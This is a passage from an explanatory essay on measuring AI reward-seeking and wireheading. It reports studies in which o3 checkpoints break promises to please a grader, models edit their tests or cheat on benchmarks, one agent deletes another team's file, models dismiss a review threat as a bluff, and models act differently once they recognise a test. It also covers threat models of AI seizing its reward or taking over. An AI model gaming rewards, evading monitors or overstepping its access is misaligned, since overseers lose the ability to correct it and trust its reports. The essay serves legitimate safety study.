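The researchers included a rival because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then told it only what EU law preferred. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the legal style. If the documents say that the grader and the rival want opposite things, a model can't please both.

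A companion article, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the resulting measure a name:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the rival. The first term is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader wants it, and the second is the same rate for the copy that believes the rival wants it. If the two rates were 80% and 30%, the grader gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties' preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the rival's would have a negative gap.

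A habit that a model already shows 98% of the time has almost no room to grow, which makes changes in percentages a poor measure to average across features. For these averages, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about the same size as one from 95% to 98%.

### How o3 changed during training

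Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capability-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever party it was set against. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents, which should have widened every gap. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on longer agentic exercises, which are closer to the coding agent's work.

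The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
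| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest when it believed the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

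The 9% figure is the closest measure of the choice that defines a reward optimizer. The late checkpoint usually left its task unfinished when it thought the grader would reward that, even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. But leaving a task unfinished can be legitimate if it keeps a promise, and two tests are too few to show that the model prefers reward across many kinds of task, as a reward optimizer would.

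The result is also relevant to whether ordinary training can produce a preference for reward, because nobody tried to give o3 one. But it comes from one run of one family of models, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

### How far to trust the grader gap

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they trained it. Alternatively, the method may fail to detect a weak tendency to please users. Either way, how much the gap changes from one version of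 a model to another is more informative than the gap's absolute size.

The two models from Redwood provided an independent check. When the models chose between two ways of constructing a list in Python, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had evidently learned something more general than how to edit them.

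These two models also show that reward-seeking and wireheading are only loosely connected. Both edited their tests, which is wireheading, but Kimi's grader gap stayed small, so a model can apparently learn tampering as a fairly narrow habit. Conversely, the late o3 checkpoint had a large grader gap on honesty in tests that involved no interference with its reward. The grader gap measures only reward-seeking, and nobody has worked out how to convert it into a measure of wireheading.

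The method has other weaknesses. Most of the tasks were short, and the extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways. A gap near zero could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the method will keep working on models that can tell when someone has implanted a belief.

### A number and a hint about reward

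*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 study of the same o3 run, uses the same kind of conflict as the earlier odd-number example. The prompt includes a hint that the wrong kind of number will earn reward, and the study counts how often the model follows it.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3, across several wordings of the instructions. It responded to hints about a "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but not to hints about a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the hint mentioned. When the researchers encoded the hint in a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the model decoded it without running the code and then followed it.

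Firm instructions didn't stop this behaviour entirely. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of the cases where it was told about a review, it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

A prompt like this contradicts itself, and the study acknowledges that the results are hard to interpret. They show which of the conflicting signals the model tends to follow and how that changed during training. The model had no reward process to tamper with, so the results are again evidence about reward-seeking rather than tampering. The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that safety training helped, but researchers disagree about how much of the drop came from removing the tendency and how much from teaching the model to recognize tests.

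### Why written reasoning about reward is ambiguous

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, but this may not reveal whether they want reward. In the discussion of the toy study, one of the researchers thought the correct interpretation of the late o3 checkpoint's motive was "we can't tell what it is", rather than the common view that it was simply seeking reward on its current task.

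A model that wants reward for its own sake might write that the grader prefers even numbers, but so might a schemer or an influence-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds another possible motive: an AI might want each of its actions reinforced. Only some of these motives would lead an AI to overwrite an unguarded score file.

Researchers would normally try to separate the motives with an honesty test, which offers a model reward for revealing that it is misaligned. But almost any mention of reward led the o3 checkpoint to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and such reasoning can justify nearly any answer.

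A commenter objected that the toy study already works as an honesty test. An AI with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to chase such an obvious hint, because developers could notice and train the behaviour away. The researcher replied that a model might reasonably expect no serious retraining over a toy task, or might have chased reward so successfully during training that it now did so without thinking about any further goal. The commenter's argument is evidence against the model carefully hiding a long-term goal, but it doesn't show whether the model wants reward or has a strong habit of looking for it.

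Models can also take actions aimed at the grader without writing about it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such actions without any mention of the grader.

Researchers can look for unwritten thoughts in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

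A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so the 5% figure is not a rate of reward-seeking, let alone of wireheading. Awareness of the grader does have some effect, however. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The changes Anthropic observed were mostly in style and presentation.

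### Why cheating rates are not rates of wireheading

The most widely reported figures come from tests of how often AI agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

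According to Faisal, "cheating" in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This was careless and possibly harmful, but the agent did not tamper with the process that scored it.

Other testers define cheating differently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that is outside the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Decoder reported that every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's automated monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, looks for "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information it wasn't supposed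 to have, such as a published solution, without altering the reward process. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, counts cheating to pass an automated check.

| Source of the figure | What the percentage is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and Faisal | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8%, depending on the model |
| NIST, as reported by *Every Model Cheats* | Logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles | 0.3% |
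| *Every Model Cheats* | Successful runs on a cybersecurity benchmark | 37.1% |
| Vaid | Agents in the first round, with no teammates' work to copy | 33% |

A reported cheating rate can more than double depending on whether it is a share of passes or of all runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 37.1% of all passes and 15.4% of all runs.

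Small changes in the situation also affect how much models cheat, so the measured percentages are not fixed properties of a model. The same study found that strict instructions against cheating cut its measure of the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the 22 models cheated more under some of the instructions. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too. The habit carried over to new problems with no teammates' work in view, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't.

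To turn a cheating rate into a wireheading rate, we would need to know how many of the cheats interfered with the scoring and how many of the runs made that possible. Suppose an agent cheats in 80 of 1,000 runs. In 60 it looks up answers or deletes things it shouldn't, and in the other 20 it edits its scoring script, which is writable in only 100 runs. The agent's cheating rate is 8%, its wireheading rate is 2%, and its wireheading rate given access is 20%. Another agent with the same cheating rate might never edit the script in the 100 runs where it could.

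## Can measured rates be extended to more advanced systems?

Statistics can extend a measured rate from thousands of runs to millions, as long as the model and the conditions stay the same. Extending it to a more advanced system is much harder, because the rate may depend on abilities and opportunities that current models lack.

### What a test with no events rules out

The comparison model in Denison's experiment never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. If every trial carries the same chance p of tampering, and the trials are independent, then the chance of seeing no tampering in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

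(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no wireheading, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, because at any higher rate at least 95% of such tests would have produced at least one case. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 30,000 acts of wireheading in a billion runs. Lowering the bound to one act per billion runs would take three billion clean trials.

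The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this particular model's rate lies below the bound. That probability also depends on what one believed about the rate beforehand.

The bound is looser if the monitor misses some tampering or the trials aren't independent. If the monitor catches only half of all tampering, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the 100,000 trials are 1,000 repeats in each of 100 coding environments, and the environment determines whether the model tampers, the testers have sampled only 100 cases. Up to about 3% of environments could then still trigger tampering.

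### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear

The rule of three treats all trials without tampering alike, although some may have come much closer to tampering than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difference by estimating an "elicitation probability" for each test prompt, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that triggers tampering once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe in a single trial, but it is far more worrying than one that triggers it once in a billion.

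Their forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the rarer, worse prompts that a larger deployment will contain.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight.

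Suppose the worst prompt in 100 makes the coding agent tamper once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 makes it tamper once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent falls by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then cause tampering about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no tampering.

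Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant, and forecast how many would lead a Claude model to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

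A tenfold error is large, but a test with no failures in n runs can't distinguish a rate just under 3/n from zero. The method's assumptions are a bigger concern. It relies on only ten prompts, so a different sample could change the slope of the line. The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 100,000 runs to a billion requires four. The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* addresses this last problem by taking real, de-identified conversations with a recently deployed model and testing how a new model would respond.

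Tail extrapolation would also take a lot of computation for wireheading. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. No single sentence corresponds to tampering with a score file, so testers would have to run the agent many times on each task. When Jones and colleagues sampled repeatedly, they needed at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. That is feasible for short answers but may not be for an agent that works for hours on each run.

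### Thresholds of opportunity and skill

Even a perfect forecast of this kind applies to only one model. A later model may differ in whether it can access its reward signal and whether it knows how to change it. If tampering was impossible in the test runs, not seeing it there is no evidence of what the model would do if it could tamper.

Suppose the coding agent has write access to its score in 1% of 100,000 runs, and is skilled enough to find and change the score in 1% of those. It could then have tampered in only 10 runs. Seeing no tampering in those 10 runs puts an upper bound of 26% on how often the agent tampers when it can. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is accurate only for larger numbers of runs.) A later agent that has access in half its runs, and can use that access 90% of the time, could tamper in as many as 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.26, or about 12%, of its runs. That is nearly 4,000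 times the bound calculated from the raw count.

Today's models can already tamper with their reward in simple ways. The models that Redwood trained had no trouble editing their test files, so such edits are rare mostly because models lack access. Keeping control of the reward after developers have noticed is far harder. If Cohen is right that a far-sighted agent won't tamper visibly until it can win, the rate could stay at zero through several generations of models and then jump, which a curve fitted to the earlier rates would not predict.

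*When can we trust model evaluations?* separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it would try to do. In a simplified scheme, developers first ask whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it were trying to. They need to test whether it would try only if the answer might be yes. For wireheading, developers could instruct a model to take over its reward in a sealed environment and track how far it gets. This could show them that models are getting close to having that ability, but not what a model will do once it has it. To find that out, they would have to test the motives of a model that is probably also good at recognizing tests.

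### Models that recognize tests

In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Newer models were better at telling the two kinds apart. They often did so because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave.

Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can change the measured rate a great deal. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one honeypot. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A correction based on Fable 5.1 would therefore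 have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured cheating in general rather than wireheading.

A measured rate of wireheading could be too high or too low, depending on what the model infers about the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied acted safely less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A true description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a false one.

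Developers rarely publish the information needed to correct measured rates for models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. Reading the model's written reasoning is also becoming a less effective safeguard, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

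### Changes in training and speed

Developers also keep changing how they train models. One common measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, and o3 also came to side with its grader during that stage. Two models with similar pretraining loss can therefore end up with different attitudes to reward.

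Training could shift further toward reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to wireheading. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that limits on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

Test results become outdated sooner when models improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, a one-year-old test result is about as far behind the newest model in pretraining loss as a seven-year-old result would have been at the old pace.

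The new pace may not last. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the jump was a one-time catch-up. But not all the evidence for faster progress comes from OpenAI's pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models trained to reason. Estimates of wireheading have to allow for this uncertainty, since nobody can say confidently how many months separate the models in today's tests from models past the threshold.

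### How much today's absence counts

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence E on a person's credence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Let H be the hypothesis that advanced agents will seize lasting control of their reward once they can succeed, and suppose someone gives it a prior credence of 30%. The evidence is that no current model has tried. If H is true, current models should hold back or be unable to try, so the probability of seeing no attempts is high, say 0.95. The remaining 0.05 covers the chance that an agent misjudges its odds and tries too early. If H is false, the probability of seeing no attempts is 1. The new credence is 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1), or about 29%.

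Repeating the observation doesn't help much, because the repeats aren't independent. If ten companies each report no attempts, the fact that their models can't yet succeed would explain all ten reports. Ten independent observations of this strength would lower the credence to about 20%.

The result depends on how far ahead the agents look. Redwood Research argues that an AI that wants reward only in its current episode, the stretch of actions that share one reward, might not mind getting caught, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards and won't get another chance. Such an AI would tamper as soon as it found an opening. If H were about agents of this sort, and current models had plenty of openings, the likelihood of seeing no attempts under H might be only 0.3, and seeing none would lower the same credence of 30% to 11%. So a lack of attempts by agents with real access is decent evidence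 against wireheading by short-sighted agents but very poor evidence against wireheading by patient ones.

### Evidence that would discriminate

To change the estimate much, researchers need observations that are considerably more likely if H is true than if it is false, or the reverse.

Measured rates might be extended to more advanced systems by following the trend across training checkpoints. Checkpoints from a single run share their pretraining and differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they have had, so a rising trend points to reinforcement learning as the cause. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. The trend they report in o3 doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim, because their definition of reward-seeking covers both. A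 more direct test would give each checkpoint write access to its score and record how often it tampers with it.

Forecasters could test such a trend before relying on it. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past capability data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Researchers could similarly take tampering rates from a series of models, all given the same access, and try to predict the newest model's rate from the others. An accurate prediction would support extending the trend by about one more generation, but not past a threshold that none of the models had reached.

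A test that offers a model real control of its reward addresses the threshold more directly. In what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", developers give an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The AI no longer needs to find a way to gain control or overcome anyone's resistance. An AI that cares only about current reward should choose the maximum even if it expects that the developers won't deploy it afterwards.

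The table applies Bayes' rule to both kinds of evidence, starting from 30% each time. The likelihoods are invented.

| Observation | Likelihood if H is true | Likelihood if H is false | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering given access rises across checkpoints | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| Tampering given access stays flat | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20% |
| The model takes the reward in an honest test | 0.4 | 0.02 | 90% |
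| The model declines in an honest test | 0.6 | 0.98 | 21% |

Accepting the reward is much stronger evidence than declining it, because an AI that wants reward might still decline. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away, or prefer to wait for a larger opportunity. Developers could make the offer more believable by building a reputation for honesty with their models, though Redwood Research warns that this might not work. Accepting could be misleading if the model guessed that the testers wanted it to take the reward. If this possibility raised the 0.02 in the table to 0.2, the 90% would fall to 46%.

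Training models to pass the test would make it uninformative. If developers penalize a model every time it takes the reward, it may learn only that such offers are not honest. The likelihood that it declines if H is true might then rise from 0.6 to 0.95, and a refusal would leave the credence in H at 29%, no more informative than the absence of attempts today. Developers can prevent this by keeping honest tests out of training, but if every new model fails them, a company racing its competitors may be tempted to train until one passes.

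## What numbers have people given, and how did they arrive at them?

Michael Cohen gave the most detailed published estimate in 2022, when he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 39% or more. In his argument, the AI kills everyone to secure its own reward, so his estimate is for a disaster that wireheading might cause. Wireheading itself could be more likely than that, or much rarer in any one agent. Most other estimates are less relevant because they cover an AI takeover for any motive. Alex Turner has addressed the question most directly, with two predictions about whether ordinary training will produce an agent that tampers with its reward.

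### Cohen's routes to survival

Cohen wrote *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize. Entrants had to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. Cohen set no limit on how long after 2070 the catastrophe might come. He listed the ways humanity could survive, gave each a credence, added up the credences and took the remainder as the probability of extinction.

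| Route to survival | Credence |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous AI in every place that matters and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using conventional means or weaker AI | 15% |
| Such a group does the same with a very advanced AI that it has built safely | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers ever run dangerous AI carelessly, though nothing prevents them | 3% |
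| Careless developers run very advanced AI, but every agent breaks at least one of Cohen's six assumptions | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

Cohen based his 20% estimate for laws on thirteen conditions. Twelve concern particular jurisdictions, such as the EU (90%), China (75%) and the US (60%), and the last is that one named researcher either finds nowhere to build such AI legally or retires first. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 0.1%. Cohen put it at 30% because he hoped they would be highly correlated, then reduced that by a third to 20% to account for failures of enforcement.

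For the next two routes, he gave a 35% chance that some group, without permission from all the governments concerned, tries to watch or attack everyone capable of building dangerous AI. He thought this was generous, since he knew of no organisation with that ambition. The 3% is low because he expected at least ten developers either to believe that almost any design is safe or to ignore his argument. A reader who trusts existing safety research more than he did could raise the 3% to 5%, which would change the total by only two points.

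Cohen made all these credences deliberately optimistic, so the 39% chance of extinction is meant as a minimum rather than his best guess. Adding them is also optimistic, because it assumes that no two routes are open at once. The first three routes are roughly mutually exclusive as he defines them. If the other two are independent of those three, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.52 × 0.97 × 0.9, or about 55%, and the chance of extinction rises to 45%. The result therefore depends less on how overlap is treated than on the credences themselves.

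### What his credences on the assumptions measure

Cohen imagined all the extremely advanced agents that careless developers might run. For each of the six assumptions, he asked how likely it is to fail for at least a certain share of those agents, rather than giving a simple probability that it is true.

| Assumption, in brief | Fails for at least this share of agents | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses as well as a person | 5% | 10% |
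| 2. Weighs the value of learning rationally | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| 4. A cheap experiment is available | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| 5. What theory doesn't rule out is probably achievable | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beats weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

Cohen doubts the second assumption most. Developers already keep many agents close to imitating people, for reasons unrelated to extinction, and this could accidentally make the assumption false. He expects the practice to become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally exceeds human performance. On the third assumption, he expects many developers to build agents on top of pretrained models of the world, which would make it easy for an agent to represent the machinery that delivers its reward.

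These doubts look large next to the 10% he allows for survival by this route because survival requires every agent to break at least one assumption. If ten agents each independently have an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

For wireheading, the chance for a single agent may be more useful, and the table gives some information about it. The second row implies that the assumption fails, on average, for at least 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 of the agents, or about 20%. (The 40% credence covers the first 40 points of the share, the 10% credence the next 40, and the 5% credence the next 10.) Cohen's argument would therefore not apply to a fifth or more of these agents because of that assumption alone. These figures are his optimistic ones, and his real credences might give a smaller share.

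The 39% also leaves out any tampering that humanity survives, such as an agent overwriting its score before its developers switch it off. On Cohen's premises, the chance that at least one agent wireheads must be at least as high as the chance that wireheading causes extinction, but the chance that a typical agent wireheads could be far lower.

### Carlsmith's steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) listed six steps that would together lead to catastrophe by 2070, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the estimates.

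| Step | Credence |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
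| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

He was least sure about the third step. He thought training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he didn't know how often a system would pretend to be safe to get deployed. He also expected smaller failures to give people some warning before the fourth step. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

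Part of the gap between 5% and 39% arises because Carlsmith counts every unforeseen future as safe, while Cohen counts it as extinction. Cohen also assumes human-level AI and sets no deadline, whereas Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070. Assuming they can be built by then raises Carlsmith's original figure to about 8%, still far below Cohen's.

None of Carlsmith's steps mentions reward, so his 5% would include an AI that seized power to make paperclips but not one that edited its own score without seizing power. To estimate the probability of a takeover in pursuit of reward, someone would have to multiply his 5% by the share of power-seeking systems that want reward. If that share were a quarter, the result would be a little over 1%.

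In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that using ordinary methods to train an AI with goals and enough understanding to scheme would produce one that performs well in training in order to gain power later. This estimate excludes AIs that want reward within the current episode, which have the most direct reason to wirehead. It leaves up to 75% for them and every other kind of AI, including the kind that developers intend.

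### Turner's two predictions

Turner's predictions concern the agent's choices, not the fate of humanity. In Turner (2025), *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he set out what evidence would prove him wrong. He loses the first prediction if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions:

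1. Given a clear choice between more reward with the task undone and a finished task with no more reward, it picks the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
2. It came to do this through standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or finetuning on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Specification gaming isn't enough.

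The second prediction is about where the behaviour came from. Turner loses it only if he has lost the first and there is at least one further result. Researchers could provide that result by reproducing the behaviour in a model that was not trained on text about AI, by showing that it survives after they reliably remove stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, or by credibly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

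Losing the second prediction can't be more likely than losing the first. Someone who gives the first loss a 10% chance, and the second a 40% chance if the first happens, should give losing both a 4% chance.

These unusually precise conditions make the first prediction narrower than "no AI will wirehead". A model that tampered in 60% of its choices would alarm most developers, but Turner would still be right. He would also be right if a company found a model that tampered more often and never published the result. The chance that his prediction fails is therefore lower than the chance that ordinary training produces an agent with a strong preference for tampering.

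### Whether any result has settled them

The closest result so far comes from the July 2026 o3 study by Højmark and colleagues. In its promise-keeping test, the late checkpoint left its task unfinished 91% of the time, siding with a grader that valued honesty. That is above Turner's 70%. But the checkpoint faced such a choice in only two tests, and neither involved an attempt to alter the reward signal, so the result meets neither the first nor the third condition.

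Other experiments meet the third condition but not the first two. Redwood deliberately produced the models that edited their tests. Denison's model tampered in far fewer than 70% of trials, and Africa and Ting's self-grading models never faced a clear choice between getting reward and finishing the task.

None of these results refutes Turner's first prediction, so they can't refute the second either. The o3 study should still lower confidence in the first, because before July 2026 it was less clear that ordinary training could make a model favor its grader so often.

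Turner's readers disagreed about how likely an AI is to care about its literal reward. One commenter made the same comparison with evolution as Turner and thought nobody really expects an AI to care about this. Another found the idea quite plausible and argued that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. A third thought o3 wants to "solve the task" in some coding settings but wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could.

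### Dividing up the possible goals

*AI Goals Forecast*, part of AI 2027's detailed scenario of how AI might develop, considers what an imagined system called Agent-3 would want. According to the forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, Agent-3 has been trained with vast amounts of reinforcement learning on short, medium and long tasks, and its developers have also tried to align it. The hypotheses include goals somebody wrote down, goals the developers intended, a distorted version of either, and reward. The forum version gives considerations for and against each.

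A list like this is useful because it makes a forecaster say what an AI might want instead of reward. But the estimate can depend on how the list is divided. Someone with no idea which of the four goals an AI would have might give each 25%. If they then split the distorted goals into two kinds and again divided their credence evenly, reward would fall to 20%, even though they had learned nothing new about AI.

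Even a good estimate of the reward hypothesis's probability would cover only Agent-3's goals, not whether the system could reach its reward process or would risk tampering with it.

### Frequencies from loosely similar events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff based his estimates on history instead of an argument about AI. He collected classes of past events that superhuman AI might resemble and counted how often they ended badly. His estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%.

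One class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the others. The share of existing species that die out as a result ranges from 0 to 67%, depending on which cases he counts. The weighted average varies by a factor of about thirteen depending on how he calculates it. It is 6.7% with an arithmetic mean and 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence.

Another class is inventions that once seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, but estimating the rate as exactly zero would be overconfident, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting point, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6%, and grouping them into seven categories gives about 6%, close to the lowest and highest figures he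 reports for this class. He warns that such estimates depend heavily on the starting point, because nobody has observed a human extinction.

He offers all of this as a starting point, and as such it is a reasonable check on anyone who is nearly certain of disaster or of safety. It is little help with wireheading, because no species or invention in these classes did its damage by taking control of its own reward. The experiments on rats and mice are a closer match to wireheading, but those animals posed no threat.

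### Surveys and tournaments

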